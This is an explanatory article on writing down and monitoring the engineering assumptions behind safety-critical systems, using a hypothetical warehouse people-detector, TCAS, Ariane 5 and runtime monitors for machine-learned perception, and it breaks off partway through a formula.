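# Recording and monitoring engineering assumptions to guard against unforeseen failures in learned systems

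## What an engineering assumption is, and why learned systems hide theirs

An engineering assumption is a statement about a system, its users or its surroundings that must be true for the reasoning about the system's safety to hold. For example, a bridge designer assumes a maximum traffic load, and the designer of a cockpit alarm assumes that the crew will hear it. Most assumptions stay true for as long as the system is in use, and many go unwritten. An accident becomes possible when an assumption is false, either from the start or because the world has changed, and nobody can notice.

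Recording and monitoring assumptions means writing them down, giving each one a check that runs while the system is in use, and deciding beforehand what to do if the check fails. The idea came partly from military planning. The research organisation RAND developed "assumption-based planning" to help the US Army plan for an uncertain future. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, applied it to the safety of engineered systems in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015). She argues that the best early warnings of an accident come from watching the assumptions that a particular system's safety depends on, and that general figures such as an industry's maintenance backlog have helped much less.

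Engineers recorded and monitored their assumptions before there were learned systems, which are systems with at least one component whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from written rules. The practice is at least as necessary for learned systems as it is for aircraft, and it is harder to carry out.

### Requirements, assumptions and limitations

A requirement states what the system must do, and an assumption states what must be true of the world for that requirement to be the right one. For example, TCAS, the collision-avoidance device that most airliners carry, displays an instruction to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. One requirement in Leveson's specification is that TCAS must protect any two aircraft that approach each other at up to 1,200 knots horizontally and 10,000 feet per minute vertically. Those numbers come from an assumption recorded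 next to the requirement, that commercial aircraft fly at up to 600 knots and climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, so two of them can close at twice those speeds.

Suppose an airline began to fly at 700 knots. TCAS would still meet its requirement and pass every test against the specification, but two of the new aircraft flying head-on would close at 1,400 knots, faster than TCAS was designed to handle. Testing a system against its requirements does not test the assumptions behind them. Another TCAS requirement covers traffic of up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, on the assumption that traffic might become that dense by 1990 and would get no denser in the following twenty years.

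A known limitation is something the designers know the system cannot do. TCAS, for example, gives no instruction to avoid an aircraft that lacks a working transponder, the radio unit that reports an aircraft's position to air traffic control. One of its recorded assumptions is that all aircraft have a working transponder. The limitation will remain until somebody redesigns TCAS, but the assumption depends on other aircraft and could become false next year. The limitation is tolerable only because of this assumption, so a manual that lists only the limitation omits what needs to be monitored.

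### Hazards and failure modes in a warehouse

In an imaginary warehouse, fifty driverless vehicles carry pallets. Each has a camera and a people-detector, which is a program that learned from labelled photographs to find people in an image. The vehicle brakes when the detector reports somebody ahead. Each vehicle runs 4,000 hours a year, for a fleet total of 200,000 vehicle-hours.

Leveson defines a hazard as a system state that leads to an accident under worst-case conditions in the surroundings. In the warehouse, one hazard is a vehicle moving towards a person it has not detected when it is already too close to stop in time. Often there is no accident because the person steps aside. Leveson (2026) gives a medical parallel in *Safety-III*, where a hospital that administers the wrong drug has entered a hazardous state even if the patient comes to no harm. Engineers work on the hazard, which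 they can control, rather than relying on the person to step aside.

A failure mode is a particular way in which something can go wrong, such as a clouded lens or a worn brake. By a standard definition, which Leveson quotes, a part has failed only if it does not do its stated job for the time and in the conditions given in its specification. Outside those conditions, a part can behave badly without having failed. For example, a brake specified for dry concrete that slides on ice has not violated its specification, and a more reliable brake would not have helped. The chapter *Safety*, from a Carnegie Mellon textbook on software with machine-learned parts, lists incorrect assumptions as a source of accidents separate from unreliable components.

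### Rare events and impossible ones

The warehouse's designers have made two assumptions about events they would rather not deal with.

Assumption A is that a person lies on the floor of a driving lane at most once per 100,000 vehicle-hours. This is a rarity assumption, meaning that the event is expected to happen, but no more often than a stated rate. At that rate, the fleet would encounter two such people in an average year. The designers know that their detector is poor at recognising people on the floor, but they accept this weakness because they expect it to matter rarely.

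Assumption B is that no vehicle ever drives with the hall lights off, because an interlock cuts the drive motors when the lights go out. B is an impossibility assumption, and the design makes no provision for driving in the dark. The vehicles have no headlights, and the training photographs include no dark halls.

A and B call for different evidence. A single vehicle moving in the dark refutes B. Judging A requires a count of events and the exposure, meaning the amount of operation the count covers, so one person on the floor is little evidence either way. For example, according to Leveson, the assumed rate of the battery event on Boeing's 787, which used lithium-ion batteries, was one in 10 million flight hours, but the event happened twice in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the assumed rate.

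Cases like this make Leveson distrust stated rates altogether. Too often the rates have no scientific basis, and after accidents investigators commonly find that engineers had identified the hazard but dismissed it as too unlikely. Leveson would ask instead whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, and would monitor every assumption that could. Leveson would treat only events as far-fetched as a meteorite striking an aircraft as impossible, and would revisit even that judgement if circumstances changed. The objection to stated rates is strong against a rate of one in a billion hours, which no fleet will run long enough to check. It is weaker against assumption A, because the warehouse accumulates 100,000 vehicle-hours every six months and the rate can be checked by counting. Under Leveson's test, assumption B would need monitoring, because interlocks break and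 electricians bypass them during repairs.

### Why training conceals assumptions

A programmer writing the people-detector by hand might include a rule that a person is an upright shape between 1.2 and 2.1 metres tall. A reviewer could see in the code the assumption that people stand up, and could object to it. A learned detector may depend on the same assumption because its training photographs happened to show people standing, but the assumption isn't written anywhere in its code.

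The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the body that advises the US government on science and engineering, treats the training examples as a learned component's specification, which for a conventional component would be a written description of its function. The training examples are always an incomplete specification, because nobody can photograph every possible scene. Safety therefore also depends on the assumption that, given an input between two training examples, the component will produce an output between the two correct answers, but nothing guarantees this.

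Training data can also introduce assumptions that no engineer would accept if asked. The National Academies cite a program for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on background snow as evidence of a bear. Its implicit assumption was that bears appear with snow, and it would have scored well on any test set in which they did.

Average scores also hide rare cases. Suppose the warehouse detector misses one in 1,000 people who are standing but four in ten who are lying down, and that one person in 10,000 in the test photographs is lying down. Its overall miss rate is then 0.104 per cent. A detector that missed only one in 1,000 people in either posture would score 0.100 per cent, and few people would notice the difference. If the vehicles move to a hall where one person in 100 is lying down, perhaps because mechanics work under the conveyor belts, the miss rate rises to about 0.5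 per cent, nearly five times the tested figure, although the detector has not changed.

This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients and then used for veterans or rural patients, among whom conditions that were rare in training are common. They say the shift can also arise because the training data covered part of the operating conditions poorly or came from a simulation that differs from the real place.

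A test score estimates performance under p₀, the distribution of images x and correct labels y in training and testing. Using it to estimate performance in the warehouse means assuming that the distribution there, p*, equals p₀, which is seldom true. A weaker assumption, called covariate shift, is that only the mix of images changes and any given image has the same correct label in both places, so p*(y|x) = p₀(y|x). An engineer who accepts this weaker assumption can correct the test score by weighting each test image by p*(x)/p₀(x), so that kinds of image more common in the warehouse than in the test data count for more.

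The correction partly works for people on the floor. The test set includes a few photographs of them, but these get large weights, so the corrected score depends heavily on a few pictures. The correction fails for the dark hall because p₀(x) is zero there, leaving no photograph to reweight. Checking whether covariate shift holds would require labelling images from the warehouse, which most operators do not routinely do.

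*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that a Stanford team found on data such as images of collapsed lungs that models which score better under training conditions do not reliably score better elsewhere. Some researchers hold that they generally do, a pattern they call "accuracy on the line".

Conventional software hides assumptions as well. The Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors produced noise when the parachute opened, and its program treated the noise as a sign of touchdown and shut off the descent engines too early. Leveson uses the case to show how a controller's model of the world can become inaccurate. Still, that program contained a rule for recognising touchdown, and a reviewer could have asked what else might trigger it. With a learned detector, the reviewer has to infer the rule from the data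 and the detector's behaviour.

### An early request for well-understood assumptions

In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015), Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, argued that part of AI safety is ordinary engineering, and that AI systems should ideally be "transparent, modular, robust, and work under well-understood assumptions". Steinhardt thought that building an AI deserved at least as much thought as building a bridge, but that the field had no good methods for obtaining any of these properties. In Steinhardt's view, machine-learning researchers had good software tools but lacked a way to engineer the statistical models that the tools produced.

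In one of the essay's examples, taken from earlier work by Hal Daumé and Daniel Marcu, a program for finding names in text scored 92 per cent on one dataset and 58 per cent on another that looked much the same. Large models pretrained on recent text now lose far less on this kind of task. A second complaint in the essay is less dated. Steinhardt wrote that researchers knew a model works on data like its training data, but had very few practically useful conditions under which a model trained in one situation would work in another. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which Steinhardt co-wrote, listed withstanding hazards and identifying hazards among four problems ready for research. Four years later the National Academies still found that the validity of learned components rests on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, above all the assumption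 that the training data vary in every important way that future surprises will. Such assumptions therefore have to be checked during use.

### The practice in outline

For the warehouse, the first step is to write an entry for each assumption, giving the reason for it, what depends on it and who is responsible for it. The entry for B would record that the detector has never seen a dark hall and that only the interlock keeps vehicles from driving in one.

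Next, each assumption needs a detector or a count. Assumption B needs a light sensor on every vehicle that raises an alarm if the wheels turn in darkness. The sensor should not share the interlock's wiring. If the interlock reads the position of the wall switch, a blown circuit can darken the hall while the switch stays on and the vehicles keep running. Assumption A needs a count of people found on the floor, taken from ceiling cameras and staff reports, along with the fleet's hours. This count should not come from the people-detector's own log, because the detector tends to miss people on the floor.

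Somebody must then respond, preferably in a way agreed beforehand. If a vehicle drives in the dark, the fleet stops until an engineer knows how it happened. If people appear on the floor more often than A allows, the vehicles slow down while the team collects new photographs and retrains the detector. Detection achieves nothing without a response. Leveson recounts that two years before the 1984 gas release at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, an audit noted that many of the plant's safety devices were inoperable or inadequate, and the company did not make sure anyone fixed them.

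All of this works only for events that somebody has foreseen. Suppose a worker carrying a large mirror crosses a lane, and the camera records a reflection of empty floor. Nobody thought of mirrors, so there is no entry, sensor or count for them. The designers have still assumed, without deciding to, that this will not happen. Leveson explains that people who cannot think of a way for an event to happen tend to conclude that it is impossible or very unlikely. Methods for listing hazards help, but none can guarantee a full list, as the textbook chapter *Safety* acknowledges.

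One partial remedy is to watch for the hazard itself as well as its known causes. Leveson holds that if a hazard occurs that engineers believed they had prevented, they should completely review how they do safety work, even if nobody was hurt. In the warehouse, that means investigating every case in which a vehicle came too close to an undetected person, whether or not a mirror was involved. This warning comes late, and may come only when someone is injured. Months without an incident do not show that the danger has passed. Leveson points out that when no losses occur, the risk has often stayed the same and only people's perception of it has changed.

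## Writing an assumption down so that it can be checked

An assumption record is a written entry that states one assumption in enough detail to check it. For example, "People rarely lie on the warehouse floor" cannot be checked as written, because it gives no rate and does not specify which parts of the floor count. A record would add both, along with why the designers believe the assumption and what they would have to change if it were false.

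Leveson wants a team to write down four things for each warning sign it watches: the assumption behind it, how to check that assumption, when to check it, and what to do if it has failed. Somebody must also be responsible for the check. She suggests that this may need to be an independent group, because project managers face conflicting pressures. Her own specifications also record the reason for each assumption and link it to the design decisions that depend on it. Listing the changes that should make somebody reread the entry, such as a new building or a faster vehicle, also helps.

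### Records for the two warehouse assumptions

| Part of the record | Assumption A | Assumption B |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A person lies on the floor of a driving lane at most once per 100,000 vehicle-hours | No vehicle drives where the light at its camera is below 50 lux |
| Kind | Rarity | Impossibility |
| Reason | At a similar site, staff logged three such people in 400,000 vehicle-hours | An interlock cuts the drive motors when the hall lights go out; 50 lux is the darkest scene in the training photographs |
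| What depends on it | Accepting a detector that misses four in ten people lying down; the speed limit in the lanes | Leaving headlights off the vehicles; leaving dark halls out of the training photographs |
| Check | Monthly count from ceiling cameras and staff reports, with the fleet's hours | Light sensor on every vehicle, on separate wiring from the interlock, active whenever the wheels turn |
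| Threshold | Six people in a year (200,000 vehicle-hours) | One event |
| Owner | Site safety manager | An electrical engineer who does not maintain the interlock |
| Response | Slow the fleet and retrain the detector | Stop the fleet until an engineer finds the cause |
| Reread when | The layout changes, or mechanics begin working under the conveyor belts | Anyone repairs the lights or the interlock, or the vehicles move to another hall |

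Filling in the entries exposes problems before any monitoring starts. Assumption B originally said that no vehicle drives with the hall lights off. But the people-detector depends on how much light reaches the camera, and a hall half lit to save electricity could still be too dark. The new wording covers that case and gives a threshold that an engineer can set on a sensor.

The entry for A gives two figures that the designers had probably never multiplied together. If a vehicle misses a real person on the floor as often as the detector misses a photograph of one, the fleet will meet two people in an average year and miss 0.8 of them, or four people every five years. A reviewer who had found "rarely" acceptable might well see the 0.8 and insist on slower vehicles before the fleet ran.

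The stated reason for A is also weak, because staff can log only the people they notice. The threshold of six allows for chance. If the assumed rate were exactly right, the fleet would reach six in only about one year in sixty.

*Introducing a Novel Systems Thinking approach inspired by STPA* (El Badaoui, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) provides a sentence pattern for stating an assumption, in which a named party assumes that a particular instruction or piece of feedback meets some standard in a stated context. Its checklist covers five points: whether the instruction or feedback is available when somebody needs it, whether it arrives in time, whether it is accurate, who has the authority to issue or override it, and within what conditions the party relies on it. For the interlock, the question about authority is the valuable one because it leads to the electricians who bypass the interlock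 during repairs, whom a question about accuracy alone would have missed.

El Badaoui and colleagues then give each assumption a measurable indicator, a threshold and a corrective action. When no instrument can observe an assumption directly, such as the assumption that an operator's training is up to date, they rely on audits and documents. They applied the method to the UK road network to show that it is feasible, but they did not show that it prevents deaths.

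### Assumption-based planning

The idea of organising plans around their assumptions came from RAND's work on Army 21, the US Army's attempt to work out how it would need to fight up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extrapolating from current trends to a most likely future. That became hard to defend when the Soviet empire collapsed and no single future looked likely. RAND proposed starting instead from something planners could know, the assumptions in their existing plans.

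*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans. An assumption is important if its failure would require significant changes to those plans, and vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false within the period the plans cover. For each assumption that is both, planners define a signpost, which is an event or threshold that shows the assumption weakening. They also define a shaping action, which tries to keep the assumption true (or to make it fail, if its failure would be welcome), and a hedging action, which prepares for its failure. In the warehouse, the interlock is a shaping action, the light sensor provides a signpost, and fitting headlights would be a hedging action.

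Important assumptions are often missing from planning documents. In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar describes how an organisation can carry out a plan successfully and then forget the assumptions that made it work. The assumptions become part of standard procedures, and eventually nobody feels able to challenge them because everybody accepts them. As part of the remedy, Dewar suggests showing outsiders a list of the assumptions with a note that these are all the planners could think of. The outsiders then tend to add something obvious that is missing. In late 2000, for example, Dewar's team pointed out to a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans appeared to assume continuous economic growth. The head of planning was surprised, and the downturn came before the company had fully considered the possibility.

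The evidence that the method works is mostly stories like this one. Dewar and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can prove the worth of a planning method in the short term. They proposed testing whether planners found it useful, and by that test they judged it a success. An engineering team has an advantage over an army here, because it can often count the events it assumed would be rare.

### The links in the TCAS II specification

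Leveson recorded the assumptions behind TCAS II, the current version of the collision-avoidance system on airliners, while helping to certify it. She used a format called an intent specification, which puts each assumption next to the requirement or design feature it explains and adds numbered pointers to related entries. For instance, the requirement to handle closing speeds of 1,200 knots is listed with the assumption that commercial aircraft fly at no more than 600 knots. If faster aircraft enter service years later, an engineer can follow the pointers from that assumption to every technical decision that depends on it.

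The tracking range of TCAS II shows why such decisions need another look. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the system must track other aircraft reliably out to 14 nautical miles. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 knots cover that distance in 42 seconds. At 1,400 knots they cover it in 36 seconds, leaving six seconds less for the system to give an instruction and the crew to follow it.

The limit on traffic works the same way. TCAS II must cope with 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 aircraft within a radius of five nautical miles, which is the number in the requirement. Many of the device's calculations depend on this density. Leveson says somebody must monitor it and recompute the safety parameters if it changes, for example because regulators allow aircraft to fly closer together.

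Other entries are about the environment in which TCAS operates. The entry for the transponder limitation refers to the assumption that all aircraft have working transponders, so anyone who learns that a country has relaxed its transponder rules can see at once what protection has been lost. The specification also assumes that the other aircraft reports its altitude to within 100 feet and will not make an abrupt manoeuvre that defeats the escape TCAS has chosen. Leveson notes that unmanned aircraft could violate this last assumption.

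One hazard in the TCAS specification is that the device contributes to a pilot losing control of the aircraft, for example by distracting the pilot with an instruction to climb or descend during take-off. The designers therefore let pilots switch these instructions off and keep only the display of nearby traffic. This solution depends on the assumption that pilots will switch them off only during take-off or on final approach to parallel runways. A pilot who left them off in cruise would have no collision-avoidance instructions. Because the specification links the hazard, the switch and the assumption, an auditor who finds pilots misusing the switch can see which protection they have removed and why the switch exists.

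Leveson recalls that documenting these assumptions did not take unreasonable effort, although she calls her experience anecdotal. She argues that engineers already think about most of them during development and would need them in writing anyway whenever they modify the system.

### Six kinds of assumption, and two that lacked upkeep

Leveson sorts safety-critical assumptions into six kinds. She describes the first three as technical and the last three as managerial and organisational.

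1. Assumptions about the hazards and how they arise. The warehouse team assumes, for example, that it knows the ways in which a vehicle could fail to see a person.
2. Assumptions that the controls work. A chemical plant's flare tower may be large enough for the greatest possible gas release when the plant opens and too small after the plant changes.
3. Assumptions about how people will operate the system and what surrounds it. At Bhopal the designers assumed that refrigeration would keep the stored chemical at a safe temperature, and the operators turned the refrigeration off.
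4. Assumptions about the development environment and process. For a learned system, these would include the assumption that the people who labelled the photographs did so consistently.
5. Assumptions about the organisation during operation, such as that managers and regulators do the jobs the safety plan gives them and that warnings reach them.
6. Assumptions within the risk assessment itself, about how vulnerable an assumption is or how severe a loss would be. These judgements can go out of date like any others.

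The fifth kind of assumption is easy to leave unchecked because it concerns colleagues more than equipment. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and the air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. The designers had foreseen such a conflict and decided that pilots should always follow TCAS. Their plan depended on the airline training its pilots to do so and on two controllers being on duty. But the airline had long since stopped giving that training, and the control centre had been leaving one controller alone at night for some time. Leveson found that apparently either nobody was responsible for making sure the training took place, or whoever was responsible was not doing it. Nobody had ever checked whether pilots followed TCAS in a conflict. If each of these assumptions had been recorded with a field for its owner's name, an empty field might have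 prompted somebody to appoint one.

The record that decision-makers use also has to stay up to date. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, engineers had assumed that the O-rings, seals in its booster rockets, would not fail together. Tests disproved this years before the accident, but Leveson reports that nobody entered the result in the database at the NASA centre where the launch decision was made.

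### An assumption hidden in the Ariane 5 software

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, swerved off course less than 40 seconds into its flight, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. The system was almost the same as the one on Ariane 5's predecessor, Ariane 4.

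The unit's program converted several quantities from 64-bit floating-point numbers to 16-bit signed integers, which cannot exceed 32,767. A larger value would cause an error and stop the computer. The engineers examined every operation that could raise such an error and found seven variables at risk. Protecting a conversion uses computing time, and they aimed to keep the computer's workload to 80 per cent, so they protected four of the variables and left the other three unprotected.

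One of the three was the horizontal bias, a quantity related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The engineers reasoned that each of the three either was physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4, which could not gain enough horizontal velocity in its first 40 seconds to reach the limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. Nearly 37 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence, its horizontal bias exceeded the limit and the back-up unit stopped. The active unit, which ran identical software, stopped about a twentieth of a second later. It sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct an error that did not exist.

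Project partners at several contractual levels had agreed to leave the three variables unprotected, but the board found no reference to a justification in the source code. Although the board praised the programme's documents for their completeness and traceability, there were so many of them that the assumption was in effect hidden from outside reviewers.

The inertial unit's specification also lacked the information that would have refuted the assumption. The partners had agreed to leave out the Ariane 5 trajectory, and the specification did not list the restrictions on the unit's use, so a reader could not have learned from it that the trajectory would exceed the unit's limit on horizontal bias.

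Engineers could have recorded the assumption in a few lines. They could have written that horizontal bias stays below 32,767 while the alignment function runs, and given Ariane 4's trajectory in the first 40 seconds as the reason. They could then have listed what depends on the assumption, which is the unprotected conversion and the operation of both inertial reference units. The line that would have mattered in 1996, when the unit flew on Ariane 5, is that somebody should reread the record whenever the unit moves to a rocket with a different trajectory.

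At least two further assumptions contributed. The faulty calculation belonged to an alignment function that Ariane 5 did not need after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, the function allowed a quick restart after a late interruption of the countdown, a feature that a launch team used once, in 1989. The partners kept it on Ariane 5 for commonality, and the board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked well. The partners had also designed the error handling for random hardware faults. Shutting down one unit and switching to its twin makes sense when a part breaks at random, but a design error causes both units to fail together.

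The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the code and its justification documents about the values of quantities, and checking these assumptions against the restrictions on the equipment's use. It also recommended giving justification documents the same attention as code. Testing could also have prevented the loss. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 accelerations would have exposed the fault, but nobody ran one, mainly because the inertial unit's specification left out the Ariane 5 trajectory. The partners did simulate complete flights, but they used software models instead of the real inertial units, partly because they assumed the units were already qualified.

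### Which assumptions deserve a record

A team can't monitor every assumption, so it has to choose. Leveson distinguishes only between assumptions that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime and those that could not. In probabilistic risk assessment, a team instead estimates how likely each event is, combines that with the severity of the harm, and directs its effort to the largest risks. Leveson names M. E. Paté-Cornell as a leading proponent of using this method to find the events that precede accidents.

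Leveson's best argument is that teams estimate the likelihood of hazards too early. In the usual preliminary analysis, a team gives each hazard a likelihood before working out how it could arise. The team may then drop a hazard with a low figure, so nobody studies its causes or finds out that the figure was wrong. Leveson lists Chernobyl, Fukushima and Challenger among the accidents in systems for which somebody had calculated a probability of one in a billion or less. She also cites studies in which different groups assessed the same system and got very different frequencies.

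Design errors are also hard to describe with a failure rate, because they do not occur at random. Horizontal bias would never overflow on an Ariane 4 trajectory and was certain to overflow on the one Ariane 5 flew, so a rate such as one in a million flights would have been wrong for both rockets.

Leveson's list of accidents shows that some calculations were badly wrong. It does not show how often such calculations are wrong, because it leaves out the systems with similar figures that never had an accident. It also does not show that teams choose better without the figures.

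The best argument for ranking assumptions by likelihood is that a team can't monitor them all. Suppose the warehouse team has listed 300 assumptions, of which 280 could plausibly fail, and has money for 40 detectors. Leveson's test removes the other 20 but doesn't rank the 280. She would rank those by the severity of the hazards they lead to, but in a warehouse nearly every hazard ends with a vehicle hitting somebody. Even rough rates would separate the assumptions much better. An event expected twice a year should get a detector before one expected once in 1,000 years, and that order stays the same if both estimates are wrong by a factor of ten. Leveson accepts that estimating probabilities causes little controversy when a system closely resembles earlier ones and good records exist.

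Judging plausibility also involves guesswork. Leveson concedes that it is reasonable to call plausibility a stand-in for likelihood, but she argues that choosing between two categories leaves less room for error than estimating a figure such as 3.5 in ten million. The choice still depends on someone's ability to imagine how the assumption could fail, so she would have the team work through the causes of each hazard before judging it.

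Much of the disagreement goes away once the team decides separately whether to record an assumption and whether to fund a detector for it. An entry is a few lines long, and rereading it occasionally takes little time. When analysts applied an early version of Leveson's approach to a new safety authority for the space shuttle, they found 250 risks, most of which needed no continual assessment. The shuttle programme was already collecting 600 measurements a month, and none of them had helped to predict the loss of Columbia in 2003. Plausibility is therefore a sensible test for whether to record an assumption, and likelihood, where it is based on counted events, is a sensible guide to how much to spend on monitoring it. The team should never delete an entry because its estimated likelihood is low.

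At Fukushima, for example, the sea wall could withstand the waves that the plant's designers considered likely, but a higher wave was possible. Leveson would have wanted the plant designed so that a wave that crossed the wall did not cut all its power. If that was too expensive, the assumption that no wave would cross the wall should at least have been on a list that somebody reviewed.

Neither test would have singled out horizontal bias on Ariane 4. The engineers had considered the overflow and had good reason to think it could not happen on that rocket. The result of each test applies to one system in one set of conditions, so someone has to repeat both tests when the system or the conditions change.

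### What machine-learning practitioners write down

For *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025), Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues interviewed 22 people who work on machine learning about how they understand and handle assumptions. They advertised in online AI communities, received 52 replies and picked people with substantial experience. Thirteen were engineers or data scientists, five were managers, and the other four included designers and ethicists. Each interview lasted about an hour, and in the second part participants commented on passages from the published documentation of three older language models, PaLM 2, BLOOM and Llama 2. The interviews can show what kinds of confusion exist, but the participants were too few and too selectively chosen to show how common a habit is.

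The participants did not agree on what an assumption is. Some thought of it as a starting point outside the technical work. One developer's most basic assumption was that numbers can model human behaviour, since without it there would be no project. Teams tend to turn such starting points into requirements or list them as limitations, and then seldom examine them again. Other participants defined assumptions in relation to a step in their work, such as cleaning the data or choosing a business goal. These are easier to examine because their purpose is clear, but they are also easy to excuse. One scientist said the team lacked the capacity to check everything and so assumed the data were correct.

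Most teams looked for assumptions only after a surprise. A technical lead described taking some features of the data for granted and questioning them only when a model performed better than expected. This habit catches failures that change the overall score, but it would miss the warehouse detector's weakness with people on the floor, because an overall miss rate of 0.104 per cent would not surprise anyone.

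Written records existed but contained little detail. Some organisations had a section for assumptions in their design documents, while others left them in change logs, and people rarely updated either after acting on an assumption. A few participants had used "assumptions trackers" in project-management software. One said that these held a simple description and the name of the person responsible, and the interviews suggest that they seldom covered why the team had made the assumption or what would follow from it. Another technical lead would rewrite an assumption several times until it was a short, clear sentence, but would later forget the reasoning behind it, which is the Ariane problem on a smaller scale.

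Forms did not necessarily help. A designer who worked with state organisations described a risk questionnaire that required a plan to mitigate each risk. Colleagues complained that a team could propose a horrific system and still pass if it wrote that it would mitigate the risks.

Mothilal and colleagues propose a remedy from informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies everyday arguments. They treat an assumption as a premise and ask its author to name the target, which is the conclusion or goal the premise supports. The author then looks for three types of assumption: what the target means, whether the chosen action is appropriate, and whether the action will achieve the target. For each assumption, the author notes whether the original document stated it or left it implicit.

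Mothilal and colleagues take an example from the PaLM 2 report. One question on a form was whether the developers had given priority to certain groups when choosing annotators, the people who label data, and the answer was "No". Mothilal and colleagues take the target to be inclusive hiring. On that reading, the answer leaves three assumptions unstated: that all groups are equally represented by default, that doing nothing is better than adjusting the balance, and that hiring is inclusive when nobody gives any group priority. Once these are written down, a reader can dispute each one, which is hard to do with only the answer "No".

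The same exercise would help with the warehouse detector. If the target is to brake for every person in a lane, defining "person in a lane" soon means asking which postures count, a question that the choice of training photographs had settled without anyone noticing. The method is better at revealing assumptions than at making sure they stay true, because it includes no check, threshold or owner. Mothilal and colleagues leave its evaluation to future work. They also warn that no form can replace thinking, because people can fill in every box without reflecting.

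The missing parts appear in a proposal for AI agents, which can write code or change a firewall faster than people can review the results. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that an organisation may rely on such a system without fully understanding it only under conditions that include explicit assumptions, evidence that others can inspect, a responsible person, and upkeep as the system changes. Dykstra also wants the organisation to list what it still does not know. The warehouse records have no line for this. A could use one because nobody knows how many people on the floor the staff fail to report.

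### Model cards and datasheets

Model cards and datasheets, the documents that machine-learning developers most often publish, were not designed to record assumptions. A model card briefly describes a trained model, including its intended uses, test results and known limitations. A datasheet describes a dataset by answering questions about who collected it, how, and what it contains. Mothilal and colleagues point out that neither contains a direct question about assumptions. The questions in both documents cover each stage of the work and are meant to reveal hidden assumptions indirectly.

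A datasheet for the warehouse photographs would describe the halls where the photographers worked, and an alert reader might notice that every hall was lit. But the reader has to make that inference without help, and a lead data scientist who took part in the interviews admitted to treating the safety reports that accompany language models as mere "terms and conditions".

A careful model card for the people-detector would include its miss rate and might list poor performance on people who are lying down. It would probably not include the designers' reason for accepting this weakness, which was that they expected a vehicle to encounter someone lying down only once per 100,000 vehicle-hours, or identify who is counting these encounters. The operators of a second warehouse could read the card, accept the limitation, and install the detector in a hall where mechanics lie under the conveyor belts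 every day.

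## Detectors for events assumed not to happen

Every assumption record includes a check, and most checks need a detector, which is a device, program or procedure that signals when an event assumed not to happen occurs. A cheap light sensor is enough for assumption B. An assumption that a learned model will handle its camera's pictures is harder to check, because no instrument measures whether the model will get a picture right.

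In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort detectors for learned systems into three families. The first checks whether the system is within its operating conditions, the second whether an input is statistically unlike the training data, and the third whether the model is likely to be wrong on a given input. They built one detector of each kind to monitor a model that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft.

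### Checking the operating conditions

An operating-conditions detector compares measurements with written limits. For the landing task, Dario and colleagues used six measurements: the distance to the runway, the vertical and sideways angles of the approach, and the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. For example, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. The assumption holds only when each of the six measurements vᵢ is within its limits aᵢ and bᵢ, so that aᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ bᵢ.

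A reviewer can read such a rule, and applying it requires no output from the model. But it covers only conditions that somebody has written down and can measure. The written operating conditions for the landing task also required clear daylight and no fog, but the image collection had no weather data, so the detector did not check the weather. Training data can also fall outside the limits. Only 64 per cent of the 12,212 training images were within them, and the team discarded the rest before training.

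When nobody knows where to set the limits, a team can learn them from the model's errors. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, ran an object-detection model on road photographs and grouped the photographs by weather, scene, time of day, brightness and contrast. They excluded the groups in which the model was unreliable. One resulting rule excludes city streets on clear nights when the picture is dark and has little contrast.

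### Comparing inputs with the training data

Written limits for the warehouse would probably not mention a smeared lens. A detector for unfamiliar inputs might still react to one, because it compares each picture with the training pictures. Dario and colleagues measured four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve over a limited range, to the values of each property and cut off the extremes. The detector measures the same properties gⱼ(x) of each new image x and flags the image if any of them is extreme:

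flag x if gⱼ(x) < Fⱼ⁻¹(q) or gⱼ(x) > Fⱼ⁻¹(1 − q) for any j

Here Fⱼ is the fitted distribution for property j, and q is a small share such as 1 per cent. When q is 1 per cent, the four ranges together reject up to 8 per cent of images even if nothing has changed since training.

SafeML, another method in this family, compares whole distributions. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, used it in a simulated convoy of vehicles that read traffic signs. For each of the three colour channels, the program computes the Wasserstein distance W between the new input and the training data, which is the least average distance one would have to move the values of one to turn it into the other. It then draws B random resamples and counts how many lie at least as far from the training data as the new input does:

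p = (1/B) × (number of resamples b with W(X*_b, X_train) ≥ W(X_new, X_train))

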